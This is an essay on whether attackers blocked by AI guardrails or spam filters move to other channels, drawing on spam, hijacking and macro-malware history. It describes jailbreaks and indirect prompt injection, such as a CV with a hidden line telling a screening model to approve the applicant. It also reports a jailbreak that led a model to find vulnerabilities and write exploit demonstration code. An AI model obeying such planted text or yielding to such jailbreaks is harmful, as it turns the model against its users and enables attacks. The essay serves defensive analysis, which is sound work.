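# How attackers shift to undefended channels when AI guardrails block common attacks

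## Spam filters, AI guardrails and the routes an attack can take

A spam filter is software that identifies unwanted email. A guardrail is any measure that stops a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, from aiding an attack, whether it is trained into the model or added around it. Spammers and attackers can both change what they send once they notice that something is blocked. Email providers have dealt with this for more than twenty years and AI companies for only a few, so the history of spam is a good place to look for what happens after a defense is introduced.

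A hypothetical mail provider receives 10,000 spam messages a month, of which 8,000 are plain-text advertisements and 2,000 take other forms. It has no filter, so all of them reach an inbox. The provider then installs a filter that stops 95% of the plain-text advertisements and none of the other spam. The next month, it receives 3,000 plain-text advertisements and 5,000 other spam messages. Has the filter failed?

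With the filter in place, users see 5,150 spam messages where they used to see 10,000, although the unfiltered forms have more than doubled and now make up nearly all of the spam that users see. Of the 8,000 attempts that used to come by the guarded route, 3,000 still do, 3,000 seem to have moved to unfiltered forms and 2,000 have stopped. If all 8,000 had moved, users would see as much spam as before. How much the filter helps therefore depends on how many attacks move and how much harm they do, since 3,000 messages that steal passwords are worse than 8,000 that sell pills.

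The mix of attacks may also change after a new defense for reasons unrelated to that defense. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, a paper from Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, Tom Fawcett tracked the words in one archive of spam through 2002 and found that topics surge and fade for reasons that have little to do with filters. The vocabulary of one bank-transfer scam surged in a single week that year. In April 2003, advertisements for playing cards with the faces of wanted Iraqis flooded inboxes, then faded.

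### How a spam filter sorts mail

SpamAssassin, a free filter that runs on many mail servers, checks each message against a set of rules. Each rule tests for one feature and carries a score. The program adds up the scores of the rules that match and counts the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, which is 5 points by default. *Adjusting Rule Scores*, an Apache SpamAssassin guide for administrators, describes this default as "quite aggressive" and recommends 8 or 10 for an internet provider with many customers.

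The guide describes a spam message that got past a filter with a threshold of 9. The message scored 1.3, so it would also have passed at a threshold of 5. About half of its score came from a rule that matches repeated exclamation marks in the subject line, and most of the rest came from small scores for formatting. The remedy is to count how often the exclamation-mark rule matches spam and how often it matches wanted mail. If it matches 300 spam messages and 3 wanted ones, the administrator should raise the rule's score, although even doubling it would not have caught this message.

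The programmer Paul Graham (2002) objected in *A Plan for Spam* that nobody, including the filter's developer, knows what a point means. Graham had spent six months writing rules of this sort before switching to a Bayesian filter, which uses probabilities instead of points. Such a filter learns from a set of spam and a set of wanted messages, calculating the ratio of each word's frequency in spam to its frequency in wanted mail. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds that a message is spam before reading it by the ratio for the word it contains.

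Suppose half of all incoming mail is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. Suppose also that the message contains a word that is 16 times as likely to appear in spam as in wanted mail.

odds after reading = 1 × 16 = 16 to 1

probability of spam = 16 / (16 + 1) ≈ 94%

With the threshold at 90%, the filter treats the message as spam.

That verdict depends on how much of the day's mail is spam and on the other words in the message. Using one person's mail over a month, Fawcett calculated that the daily share of spam varied between 32% and 90%. On a 32% day, the odds of spam start at about 0.47 to 1. The same word raises them to 7.5 to 1, a probability of 88%, which is just low enough for the message to be delivered. Adding a word that is four times as likely to appear in wanted mail as in spam lowers the original example's odds from 16 to 1 to 4 to 1, or 80%. Spammers exploit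 this arithmetic when they pad their messages with innocent words.

Graham's own filter used the fifteen words in a message whose probabilities were furthest from 50%. It counted each appearance of a word in wanted mail twice, because losing a real letter is much worse than seeing one more advertisement. Under that rule, the word in the example gets 16/18, or 89%, and would no longer be enough by itself to mark a message as spam. On Graham's mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and threw away no wanted ones. One spam message got through because it happened to mention several programming languages and the name of a friend.

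Later filters refined the formula. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley, examines one of them, SpamBayes, which gives each message a score from 0 to 1. By default, it classifies messages scoring up to 0.15 as wanted mail, those above 0.9 as spam, and those in between as "unsure". Filters can also combine the two designs. SpamAssassin, for example, can treat the output of a Bayesian learner as one more rule with its own points.

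Anyone can download SpamAssassin's standard rules and test a message against them before sending it. A Bayesian filter trained on one person's mail is harder to test against in advance. It also keeps learning, so a misspelling meant to dodge the filter soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling, because hardly anyone else writes it. But a filter that counts words can't read the ones in a sales pitch sent as an image. Spammers also choose some of the mail that the filter learns from.

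### The layers of an AI guardrail

AI companies stack several defenses on top of one another, and the stacks look much alike from company to company.

The innermost guardrail is safety training, in which the developer trains the model itself to refuse certain requests. Some of these requests still get through. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

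Classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check what goes into the model and what comes out. They are the guardrails most like a spam filter. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trains some of its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of what the model may and may not help with. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an added classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its next word, and can cut an answer off partway. As with spam filters, someone has to choose the threshold for blocking. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful one has to look very clearly safe to get through.

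A further layer limits what the model can do. Many models now send email, run code or search company files, so an attack on them can do more than produce bad text. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that ordinary software controls on these powers matter more than attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. David C endorses the rule that a model reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. Such a limit holds even after an attack has fooled the model. David C is wary of lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

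Account monitoring works on a longer timescale. OpenAI automatically checks across conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Anthropic investigates repeated violations and can act against the account. A spam filter that judges messages one at a time lacks this kind of monitoring, though blocklists of known senders come close.

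OpenAI argues for layered defenses because severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so a defense that fails at one step need not lead to severe harm. This is persuasive as long as the layers fail for different reasons. If one trick defeats both the model's training and the classifier, using both adds little protection over using one.

### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably, a confusion that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained about. The distinction matters here because a jailbreak usually comes from the language model's user, while a prompt injection can come from someone else, through a web page or email that the model reads.

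In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words or arranges a forbidden request so that the model complies despite its guardrails. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker may never use the AI system. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV, telling whatever model screens applications to approve the candidate. The victim is the recruiter who runs the model. The attack can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is supposed to work on as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them.

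The layers of defense don't protect equally against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Monitoring accounts can catch a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but it is less useful against injection, where the account belongs to an innocent person. Limiting the model's tools helps a great deal against injection but does almost nothing to stop a user who only wants the model to produce text.

Protection can also vary within one kind of attack. In OpenAI's tests of known prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 when the instructions arrived through connectors, which link the model to a user's other services, and 0.910 when they arrived through search results and function calls. The second set contained stronger attacks, so the route alone may not explain the gap, but an attacker choosing between the routes would still notice it.

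### Channel, technique and target

A channel is a route by which an attack reaches its target. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) groups the entry points for attacks on language models into eight stages, from collecting training data to maintaining a finished product. Many of these entry points have a counterpart in email.

| Channel | Spam | Language models |
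|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Subject line and body of a message | The prompt that a user types |
| Images | A picture of the advertisement | A picture or screenshot that the model reads |
| Outside material | Attachments and linked web pages | Web pages, documents, emails and code that the model retrieves |
| Repeated contact | No close counterpart where a filter judges each message alone | A long conversation that approaches its aim by degrees |
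| Identity | New addresses and hijacked mail servers | New accounts |
| Learning data | Mail on which the filter trains | Training data, fine-tuning data and stored memories |
| Another service | Instant messages, comment sections | A different model with weaker guardrails |

A technique is a particular way of building an attack within a channel. When spammers began putting stray punctuation inside suspicious words, they changed technique but not channel, because the message was still text. A filter could deal with it by stripping out the punctuation. A spammer who turns the same words into a picture has changed channel, and stripping out punctuation won't help. A defender can often meet a new technique by retraining or adjusting an existing defense, while a new channel may need a defense that does not exist yet.

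Attackers can also change targets. A spammer may send the same message in the same way to customers of a provider with a weaker filter, and an attacker whose prompt injection fails against one company's assistant may try another's. The original defender sees a success, but the harm shifts to people who had no part in the decision to block the attack.

A different model can be either another target or another channel, depending on the attacker's goal. If an injection is aimed at one company's files, another company's model is another target, but it is another channel for a user who wants a piece of hacking code and doesn't care where it comes from.

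A case from June 2026 shows the second situation. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, to identify software vulnerabilities despite its guardrails and, in one instance, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. It said it expects people to find other jailbreaks. Its tests also showed that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic cited this as evidence that the jailbreak was minor, a conclusion that serves its interests. The finding also means that anyone who wanted that particular output could have gotten it from another model, whether or not Fable 5 had the new classifier.

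Displacement is the reappearance of blocked attacks in another channel, technique or target, or at another time. An adaptive attacker changes method in response to the defense in place. Natanzi and Tang describe a highly capable kind, who sends many queries and uses each response to improve the next query. Displacement in the aggregate does not require such capable attackers. If the people who relied on a blocked method quit and those who already used a different one become more numerous, the overall mix of attacks shifts even though no individual has changed methods.

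### Where spam is a poor guide

Graham estimated that at most 15 in a million recipients responded to spam, compared with 3,000 in a million for a mailed catalog. Spam was profitable only because sending it cost almost nothing. A filter that stops 95% of messages cuts those 15 responses to less than one, so it can miss many messages and still make spam unprofitable. Graham expected spam to end this way.

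Some people who misuse AI need only one successful jailbreak. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success after n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A guardrail that stops 99% of attempts may therefore do little against a patient person. The main reason to doubt this calculation is account monitoring, because 300 failed attempts leave a trail. A plan that needs many separate answers from the model also gives the defender more chances to intervene. Other misusers, such as someone who uses a model to write scam letters by the thousand, face the same economics as spammers, so the history of spam should be a fairly good guide to their behavior.

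Designers of spam filters and AI guardrails also weigh mistakes differently. Spam filter designers lean towards letting messages through, because losing a legitimate email is worse than receiving spam. Fawcett assumed for one calculation that it is ten times as bad. AI companies lean towards blocking when the potential use is among the most dangerous. OpenAI said that its safeguards against hacking with GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, and it accepted that some legitimate users would find this a nuisance. How much a company can block depends on how many false alarms its customers will tolerate.

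Spam filters and AI guardrails can also differ in who runs them. Graham wanted each user to have a personally trained filter and favored using many kinds of filter at once, since a message tuned to beat one might fail against another. A few companies run most of the guardrails on the leading AI models. A jailbreak that beats one of these guardrails may work for everyone with access to that model, but the company can also fix the guardrail for everyone at once, as Anthropic did in under three weeks with Fable 5. A company can't do this for people who privately run a model whose weights are free to download, because they don't have to go through its classifier and no one monitors their account.

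A spam message has to persuade a person. Graham called the message the spammer's Achilles heel because, however it is delivered, it must end up as a recognizable sales pitch, and the blander it gets, the fewer people respond. But the input to a language model can be a string of characters that means nothing to a person, as long as the model reacts to it. The answer to a jailbreak still has to be useful to the attacker, so classifiers that read the model's output have something to look for even when the request is well disguised.

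## The view that blocked attackers move to whatever is undefended

Economists who study terrorism have long expected a blocked attacker to look for another way to attack. One of them, Walter Enders, compares terrorist groups with businesses in the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*. Both have limited resources, so when one type of attack starts to require more resources, a rational group switches to a similar type. By the same reasoning, an AI company that blocks the most common jailbreak should expect attackers to use that jailbreak less and other attacks more.

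### How an attacker chooses a channel

In the simplest version of this idea, an attacker estimates what an attempt through each channel is worth on average:

return = value of success × chance of success − cost of an attempt

The attacker then uses the channel with the highest return, or gives up if no channel has a positive return. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, Landes applied an early version of this reasoning to hijackers, who also have to consider the risk of capture and prison.

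Suppose an attacker wants an AI assistant to hand over a company's files, which are worth $1,000 to the attacker. The attacker can hide instructions in a web page, an email or an image that the assistant will read. The company adds a guardrail that screens web pages and cuts the success rate of attacks through them from 10% to 1%.

| Channel | Chance of success | Cost of an attempt | Return before the guardrail | Return after the guardrail |
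|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 10%, then 1% | $20 | $80 | −$10 |
| Emails | 6% | $20 | $40 | $40 |
| Images | 5% | $30 | $20 | $20 |

The attacker switches from web pages to emails. Every attack has moved, but the guardrail has still helped, because 6 in 100 attempts now succeed instead of 10. The attacker gains less from emails than it did from web pages, or it would have been using emails already. The switch may still be worse for the victim. If each theft through a web page costs the company $5,000 and each theft through an email costs it $10,000, the losses from 100 attempts rise from $50,000 to $60,000.

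A weaker guardrail might not make attackers switch channels. If it cut the chance of success on web pages only to 7%, the return there would be $50, still more than the return on emails. If the company guarded all three channels well enough to push every return below zero, the attacker would stop. The formula therefore allows for persisting, moving and quitting. People who expect displacement assume that most attackers have a second channel that is still profitable.

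Whether blocked attackers move to an undefended channel depends partly on what they know. Landes's formula uses the hijacker's own estimate of the risk of capture, and such estimates can take years to become accurate. In 1969, 96% of US hijackers tried to reach Cuba. By 1972 only 25% did, as news spread, partly through returning hijackers, of how Cuba treated them. A user who attempts a jailbreak learns from the answer within seconds whether it worked, but someone who plants instructions in a web page may never find out whether an AI assistant read them.

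The table also gives every attacker the same chance of success, although attackers differ in skill. But only a few attackers need to be inventive if the rest can copy them. Vumetric's *No more macros?* (2023) reports an observation by the email security company Proofpoint that one or more criminal groups will adopt a new technique and many others will be using it within weeks or months.

The last assumption is that switching costs nothing. Suppose learning to attack through email has a one-time cost of $200. An attacker who plans three attempts can expect to earn $120 from them and won't switch, but one who plans a hundred can expect $4,000 and will. So a guardrail should displace the professionals and discourage many of the amateurs. The displaced share, the fraction of attempts in guarded channels that moves to unguarded ones, will then be between zero and one.

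With AI, a large share of blocked attacks will probably move elsewhere. A user can paste a refused request into another company's chatbot in under a minute, and several less capable models could produce what the Fable 5 jailbreak produced. Many spammers changed channels even though it took them more work.

### Spam in pictures

Eugene Kaspersky, co-founder of the security company Kaspersky, writes in *Wham, Spam, Thank You Ma'am* that by 2003 most people had a filter for plain-text spam and that simple text advertisements had become much less effective. Spammers responded by putting their words into pictures. At first, many messages only linked to a picture on a website. Graham-Cumming (2006) recounts in *The rise and rise of image-based spam* that mail programs then began to block linked pictures by default, so spammers attached the pictures to the message.

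Spam filters began identifying an attached picture by its fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the file. Identical files have identical codes, so one fingerprint can catch a million copies of a picture. But changing a single pixel gives the file a new code. By 2005, spammers were varying the borders, background colors or a few random pixels in every copy, Carsten Dietrich of IBM wrote in SC Magazine's *The future of image spam*. Filter makers responded with fingerprints that stayed the same when a picture changed slightly.

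Even then, pictures carried only about 1% of spam in June 2005, although spammers had known the trick for years. Kaspersky's review of spam in 2006 attributes this to the large amount of computing power needed in 2003 and 2004 to make a different picture for each message. In 2005, spammers relied on speed instead, finishing a mailing before the filters could react. Filters became faster in 2006, and the spammers went back to pictures. This fits the economic model well, because spammers made little use of the more demanding channel until a defense made the easier one less effective.

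Image spam then grew very fast. Graham-Cumming cites figures from IronPort, an email security company, showing that it made up 16% of all spam by June 2006. Out-Law's *Spam volumes rocket as images bypass filters says security firm* gives IronPort's figure as a little over 12%. IronPort also said that 78% of image spam passed through older filters.

The next defense was optical character recognition, software that converts pictures of text into text. Users of the SpamAssassin filter had discussed it since 2002, and add-ons for it appeared in early 2006. Spammers were already drawing random lines and speckles over their words to make them harder for such software to read. In August 2006 they started sending animated pictures, which showed frames of noise for a fraction of a second and then the advertisement for up to ten minutes. Filters could counter this by looking for the longest-lasting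 frame. Spammers then spread the words over several frames, none readable alone, and the developers of a SpamAssassin add-on made it merge the frames before reading them. Kaspersky saw animated spam peak in September and October and drop sharply from late November.

By this time, some of the pictures were so distorted that people had trouble reading them too. The disguises also made the spam easier to detect, because ordinary pictures in email seldom contain a lot of text in a few odd colors. A filter could therefore catch many spam pictures without recognizing any of the text. Eugene Kaspersky says that full text recognition never caught on in filters because it handled distorted text badly and used too much computing power.

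Image spam peaked in January 2007. The monthly shares below are from the security company Symantec, whose reports include *The State of Spam* (2007). eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust* reports Symantec's later figures.

| Month in 2007 | Image spam as a share of all spam |
|---|---|
| January | nearly 52% |
| March | 37% |
| April | 27% |
| May | 16% |
| June | 14.5% |
| August | 10% |
| September | 7% |

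Other companies saw different mail and got different numbers, but all of them found a decline. IBM put the peak at a little over 40%. Kaspersky's figures for the Russian internet show a slower decline, from 23% in April to 18.8% in June.

Total spam did not fall along with image spam. Symantec found that spam stayed at around 65% of all email through May. If it was also 65% in January, image spam fell from about 34% of all email to about 10%, while other spam rose from 31% to 55%. *1 billion messages not served* (Swidler, 2007) reports that Postini, a filtering service Google had just bought, recorded more spam in 2007 than in any earlier year. These figures count what spammers sent rather than what reached inboxes, so they are evidence that spammers kept trying but don't show that the filters failed.

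### What ended image spam

*Spam evolution* (2007), Kaspersky's report on the spring of that year, argued that image spam was declining because filters had become good at catching it. Kaspersky sells filters, so it had a commercial reason to favor this explanation.

Eugene Kaspersky later gave a different explanation for the decline of image spam. Spammers had started sending their mail through botnets, networks of infected home computers, which made plain text so cheap to send that elaborate pictures were no longer worth the trouble. The timing doesn't fit this theory well, because Postini saw the surge in botnets begin in September 2006, when image spam was still increasing.

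A third possibility is that image spam declined because fewer people bought what it advertised. Most image spam at the peak promoted obscure stocks, and IBM researchers said in SC Magazine's *Image spam spikes* that this business later became less lucrative. In Kaspersky's data, personal finance spam, which was mostly stock spam, fell from 8.6% of all spam in 2006 to 2.1% in May 2007, at about the same time as image spam declined.

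The filters probably started the decline in image spam. While attached pictures were disappearing, spammers were putting the same kind of stock advertisement on picture-hosting websites and into PDF files. They would have had no reason to do that if stock spam had stopped making money or if they had decided that plain text was good enough. The low cost of text better explains why image spam did not recover than why it declined.

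If so, many spammers ended up in the best-defended channel. Eugene Kaspersky concedes that filters caught text better than pictures, and yet "simple dumb spam" won. The economic model allows for this, because a low cost can make up for a low chance of success. But blocked attackers then go where the return is highest, so "whatever is undefended" is a poor description of their destination, and a defender who looks only for unguarded channels may look in the wrong place.

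Image spam also came back from time to time. IBM measured it at 13.5% of spam in one week of October 2008 and 13% in a week of April 2009. It returned in December 2013 with almost none of the old disguises, and spammers used each picture for six days on average. IBM was not sure why, but suggested that after nearly five years the spammers might have assumed filters were no longer prepared for it.

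### The summer of PDF spam

The move to PDF files looked at first like a repeat of image spam. *PDF Spam* (Johnston, 2007), a paper from the filtering company MessageLabs, says the move followed improvements in image filters. Spammers soon began to randomize the PDF files and even corrupt them deliberately, much as they had varied their pictures. Symantec tracked one mailing that sent a stock advertisement in a PDF file to more than 30 million people between June 17 and June 27. Kaspersky estimated that 2% to 6% of spam used PDF files in late June. The security company Sophos measured a share of 30% on August 7, during a campaign to push up the price of a single stock.

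Microsoft's *Where has all the pdf spam gone?* (2007) reports that the company's rules for catching PDF spam went from a couple of million matches a day to a few tens of thousands after August 20, although the total amount of mail had not dropped. It lists several possible explanations besides spammers giving up: other rules might be catching the messages first, blocklists of known senders might be stopping them before their contents were scanned, or the statistics might be wrong. SC Magazine reported that Sophos also saw PDF spam fall to almost nothing, which makes a mistake in Microsoft's statistics less likely.

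Sophos thought that spammers had not gotten the results they wanted. That is plausible, because most mail programs display an attached picture automatically, but the recipient has to open a PDF file. The chance of success in the model is the chance that the message passes the filter multiplied by the chance that the recipient then reads it and responds. If a PDF file is five times as likely as a picture to pass the filter, but recipients who get it are only a tenth as likely to read it, switching to PDF files halves the spammer's audience.

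PDF spam repeats the first half of the pattern, in which a better filter sends spammers to a new channel. But it lasted about two months, and may not have ended because of filters. Swidler notes that spammers that year also tried spreadsheets and an audio file promoting a stock. Someone looking at only a few weeks of data could easily mistake such a burst of experiments for a lasting shift.

### Metal detectors and kidnappings

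The best-known statistical evidence for displacement comes from research on terrorism. From January 5, 1973, US airlines had to search all passengers and their carry-on bags for weapons. Landes counted 124 hijackings of US aircraft between 1968 and 1972 and only one in 1973. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) examined what happened to other kinds of attack.

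They used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, broken down by type, and combined two statistical methods. The first, vector autoregression, predicts each type of attack from the recent numbers of every type. The second, intervention analysis, adds a variable that changes when a policy begins. A simplified equation for hijackings looks like this:

hijackings this quarter = a + b × hijackings last quarter + c × kidnappings last quarter + d × policy + unexplained variation

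The policy variable is 0 before 1973 and 1 afterwards, so d measures the immediate effect of the metal detectors. The long-run effect can be larger, because fewer hijackings in one quarter also mean fewer in the next. For example, if d were −6 and b were 0.4, the long-run effect, ignoring kidnappings, would be −6 / (1 − 0.4) = −10, or 10 fewer hijackings a quarter. A matching equation for kidnappings shows whether they rose at the same time by more than their recent history would predict.

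Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased assassinations and other hostage-taking, such as kidnappings and building seizures. When the United States fortified its embassies, building seizures fell in the long run and assassinations rose. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, add that attacks on US diplomats moved off embassy grounds. They also point out that kidnappings, one of the substitutes for hijackings, caused more casualties than hijackings did in the 1970s.

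However, attacks on diplomats and their premises, which the study calls diplomatic incidents, fell after the airports installed metal detectors, even though the detectors did not protect these targets. Criminologists use the term "diffusion of benefits" for a fall in attacks that a defense did not directly address. Some types of attack evidently rise and fall together, so a defense against one can also reduce the other.

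The method can show that several types of attack changed at about the time a policy began, by more than past patterns would predict, but not that anyone who would have hijacked a plane kidnapped somebody instead. It also has trouble separating the effects of policies that start together. The United States and Cuba signed a treaty to punish or extradite hijackers on February 15, 1973, and in quarterly data it starts in the same quarter as the metal detectors. That matters less for the rise in kidnappings, since either policy would have made hijacking less attractive.

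Another explanation for the fall in hijackings is that hijacking was a fad that had passed. Landes tested this by adding the number of foreign hijackings to the analysis as a measure of how fashionable hijacking was. The effect of a higher risk of capture in the United States stayed about the same. US deterrence also had no significant effect on foreign hijackings, though it should have appeared to have one if its apparent effect at home were a coincidence.

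Landes's account of the hijackers suggests that displacement has a limit, because attackers move to a new channel only if it gives them what they wanted from the old one. Until 1972, most hijackers wanted a free trip to Cuba, which kidnapping a diplomat would not get them. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler expect substitution between hijackings and other hostage-taking because both can bring ransom, the release of prisoners and publicity.

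Later research is consistent with Enders and Sandler's findings. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website, summarizes a 2006 review of five studies of airport security by Cynthia Lum and two colleagues. On average, tighter security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings per period and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The change in the combined total was not statistically significant. These results seem consistent with complete displacement, but also with a real rise or fall in total attacks, and four of the five studies drew on the same two decades. The total also counts a bloodless hijacking and a fatal bombing as one attack each.

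Some attackers kept hijacking planes but changed their technique. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe a partial return of hijackings between 1978 and 1981, when hijackers got past the metal detectors with plastic guns or threatened to set fire to bottles of liquid they said was flammable.

### Microsoft's block on macros

A more recent case is closer to AI guardrails, because a software company changed a default setting and security firms measured how criminals responded. Macros are small programs inside Office documents. For years, criminals emailed documents containing malicious macros and persuaded recipients to switch them on. Proofpoint counted more than 700 campaigns in 2021 that used macros written in VBA, Office's main programming language, and almost as many that used an older, Excel-only kind.

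Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would disable the older kind of macro by default, and in February 2022 that it would block VBA macros in files from the internet. The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* describes how Microsoft briefly withdrew the second change in July after some customers complained, then reinstated it. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* compares the number of campaigns using each type of attachment in October 2021 and June 2022.

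| Type of attachment | Change in campaigns |
|---|---|
| Documents with macros | down about 66% |
| Container files and Windows shortcuts together | up nearly 175% |
| ISO disk images, one type of container | up more than 150% |
| Windows shortcuts alone | up 1,675% |
| HTML files | more than doubled, but still few |

For VBA macros alone, Computer Weekly gives Proofpoint's counts as just under 70 campaigns in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022.

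Windows attaches a mark to files from the internet, and Office blocks macros in files that carry it. Documents extracted from container files, which hold other files inside them, did not always inherit the mark, so some criminals kept using macros and sent the documents inside containers instead. The 66% drop in directly attached documents therefore overstates how many criminals gave up macros.

The percentages also don't show what share of the lost macro campaigns was displaced, because that depends on the starting counts. Suppose Proofpoint first observed 100 macro campaigns, and the number then fell by 66. If there were about 38 container and shortcut campaigns at the start, a 175% rise would replace all 66. If there were only 20, the same rise would add 35 campaigns, replacing about half of those lost.

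The case is a natural experiment in the sense that Microsoft imposed the change on criminals, on known dates. But it has no comparison group to show what criminals would have done if Microsoft had left macros alone. Proofpoint's count also begins with the first announcement, months before the VBA block took effect, so it mixes criminals who had hit the block with any who were preparing for it. One large group can also distort the totals. Use of the older Excel macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware had sent out more campaigns than usual.

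But Proofpoint tracks criminal groups individually, so it can show identifiable attackers changing their methods after a defense was announced. That is much better evidence of displacement than two lines crossing on a chart, and the terrorism studies lack it. More than half of the 15 groups Proofpoint saw using ISO files had started after January 2022, and at least 10 groups had started using Windows shortcuts since February. The Emotet group, which normally relied on macros, went quiet in April and then began to send zipped shortcuts and Excel add-ins.

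Sophos's data was more mixed. In *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images as macro usage dwindles*, Wixey reports that detections of the main Office formats fell between April and September 2022, while detections of disk images rose and peaked in July. Detections of obscure archive formats rose until mid-June and then showed no clear trend. Detections of common archive formats such as ZIP barely changed, apart from a spike in September. Wixey thought it was too early to say that criminals were abandoning Office files for good.

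When macros were blocked, attackers largely did move to undefended methods. IBM later found that emails carrying documents with VBA macros had fallen by 93% in a year. No single method replaced them. HTML smuggling, which hides malicious code inside a web page attached to an email, rose sharply from June 2022, peaked in October and returned in February, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and several groups had turned to PDF attachments by December.

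Proofpoint correctly predicted that criminals would move, but it at first expected them to favor Excel add-ins, whose use rose only slightly. Defenders who believe in displacement still have to work out which channel attackers will use next.

The new methods also have a drawback for the criminals. In several attacks that Sophos investigated in August 2022, the victim received an email, followed a link, downloaded a disk image and opened a shortcut inside it, which ran a script that loaded the malware. Wixey points out that a longer chain of steps gives defenders more places to stop the attack.

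## The view that most attackers keep to cheap, familiar methods

Attackers do not use most of the known ways to attack a computer. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites a count in which web attackers exploit about 100 of the 50,000 software vulnerabilities in public databases. If being undefended were enough to make a channel attractive, attackers would exploit far more of these vulnerabilities. People who doubt that blocked attackers commonly switch channels argue that many lack the skill, tools or motive to do so, and that many open channels would not be worth attacking. If they are right, an AI company that blocks the most common jailbreak should expect many of the people who use it to give up or keep trying it.

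### What criminologists have found

Criminologists have often tested for displacement. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding instead of trying to reform criminals. The evaluations contained 574 observations, each a check for one type of displacement or diffusion of benefits. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion in 27%.

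The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police, breaks down 572 of these observations by type.

| What could change | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
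| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Place was the only category in which diffusion was more common than displacement. Excluding place, displacement appeared in 28% of the remaining 300 observations and diffusion in 17%.

Changing attack channels is most like what criminologists call tactical displacement, in which an offender commits the same crime by a different method. This type of displacement was nearly twice as common as diffusion, although with only 11 cases against 6, the gap could easily be chance. The even split in the headline figures therefore doesn't carry over to attack channels. Better evidence for the doubters is that 38 of the 49 checks for a change of method found none.

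Evidence from policing physical places is a poor guide to AI because moving is much easier online. Burglars who move across town have to learn new streets, and they may not know where the extra patrols end. The Center expects diffusion when offenders overestimate how far a crackdown extends or decide that the remaining opportunities are no longer worth the effort. A chatbot user doesn't have to travel and can find out what a guardrail allows by typing another request. Some diffusion could still occur if users who fear losing their accounts also stop making other forbidden requests.

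### What the crime figures can prove

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently recorded whether each study's evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. They did not require proof that the same offenders had moved. Many of the studies were too weakly designed to establish whether displacement or diffusion had occurred, and a few reported displacement without giving data. The Center recommends treating the percentages as a general guide.

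The percentages also measure how often displacement appeared, not how much crime moved. A scheme that displaced 5% of burglaries counts the same as one that displaced all of them. Most of the studies could not be used to compare the amount of crime displaced with the amount prevented. Thirteen could be used this way for displacement to other places, and on average less crime moved than the schemes had prevented.

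A study can also miss real displacement. Suppose new locks prevent 100 burglaries a year in one district, but 60 of them happen elsewhere instead, spread evenly over ten districts that usually have 200 each. Each of the ten then has 6 more, a rise of 3%. Chance alone often moves a count of 200 by 14 or more, so an evaluator who checked one of the ten would probably report no displacement, even though 60% of the prevented burglaries had moved.

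Offenders may also move to places where the evaluator has no data, or to crimes that victims rarely report. An AI company has the same problem when a blocked user switches to a competitor's model, because in the company's own records that user looks the same as one who gave up.

This is unlikely to explain all of the missing displacement. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a later review of 43 studies, looked at crime prevention in larger areas and also found that displacement was uncommon. Researchers have also looked for likely substitutes in individual cases. After new identity checks greatly reduced check fraud in Sweden, they found no sign that offenders had moved to such crimes. After police closed streets and stepped up patrols around a prostitution market in London, many of the women gave up the trade. They had not been committed to it and had seen it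 as an easy way to make money.

Like the economic model of how attackers choose a channel, the Center's guide predicts that professionals will look for another opportunity and casual offenders will stop. A low share of displaced attempts could therefore be misleading, because if casual offenders make most of the attempts and professionals do most of the harm, most attempts could stop without removing most of the harm.

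### Why so many weak defenses survive

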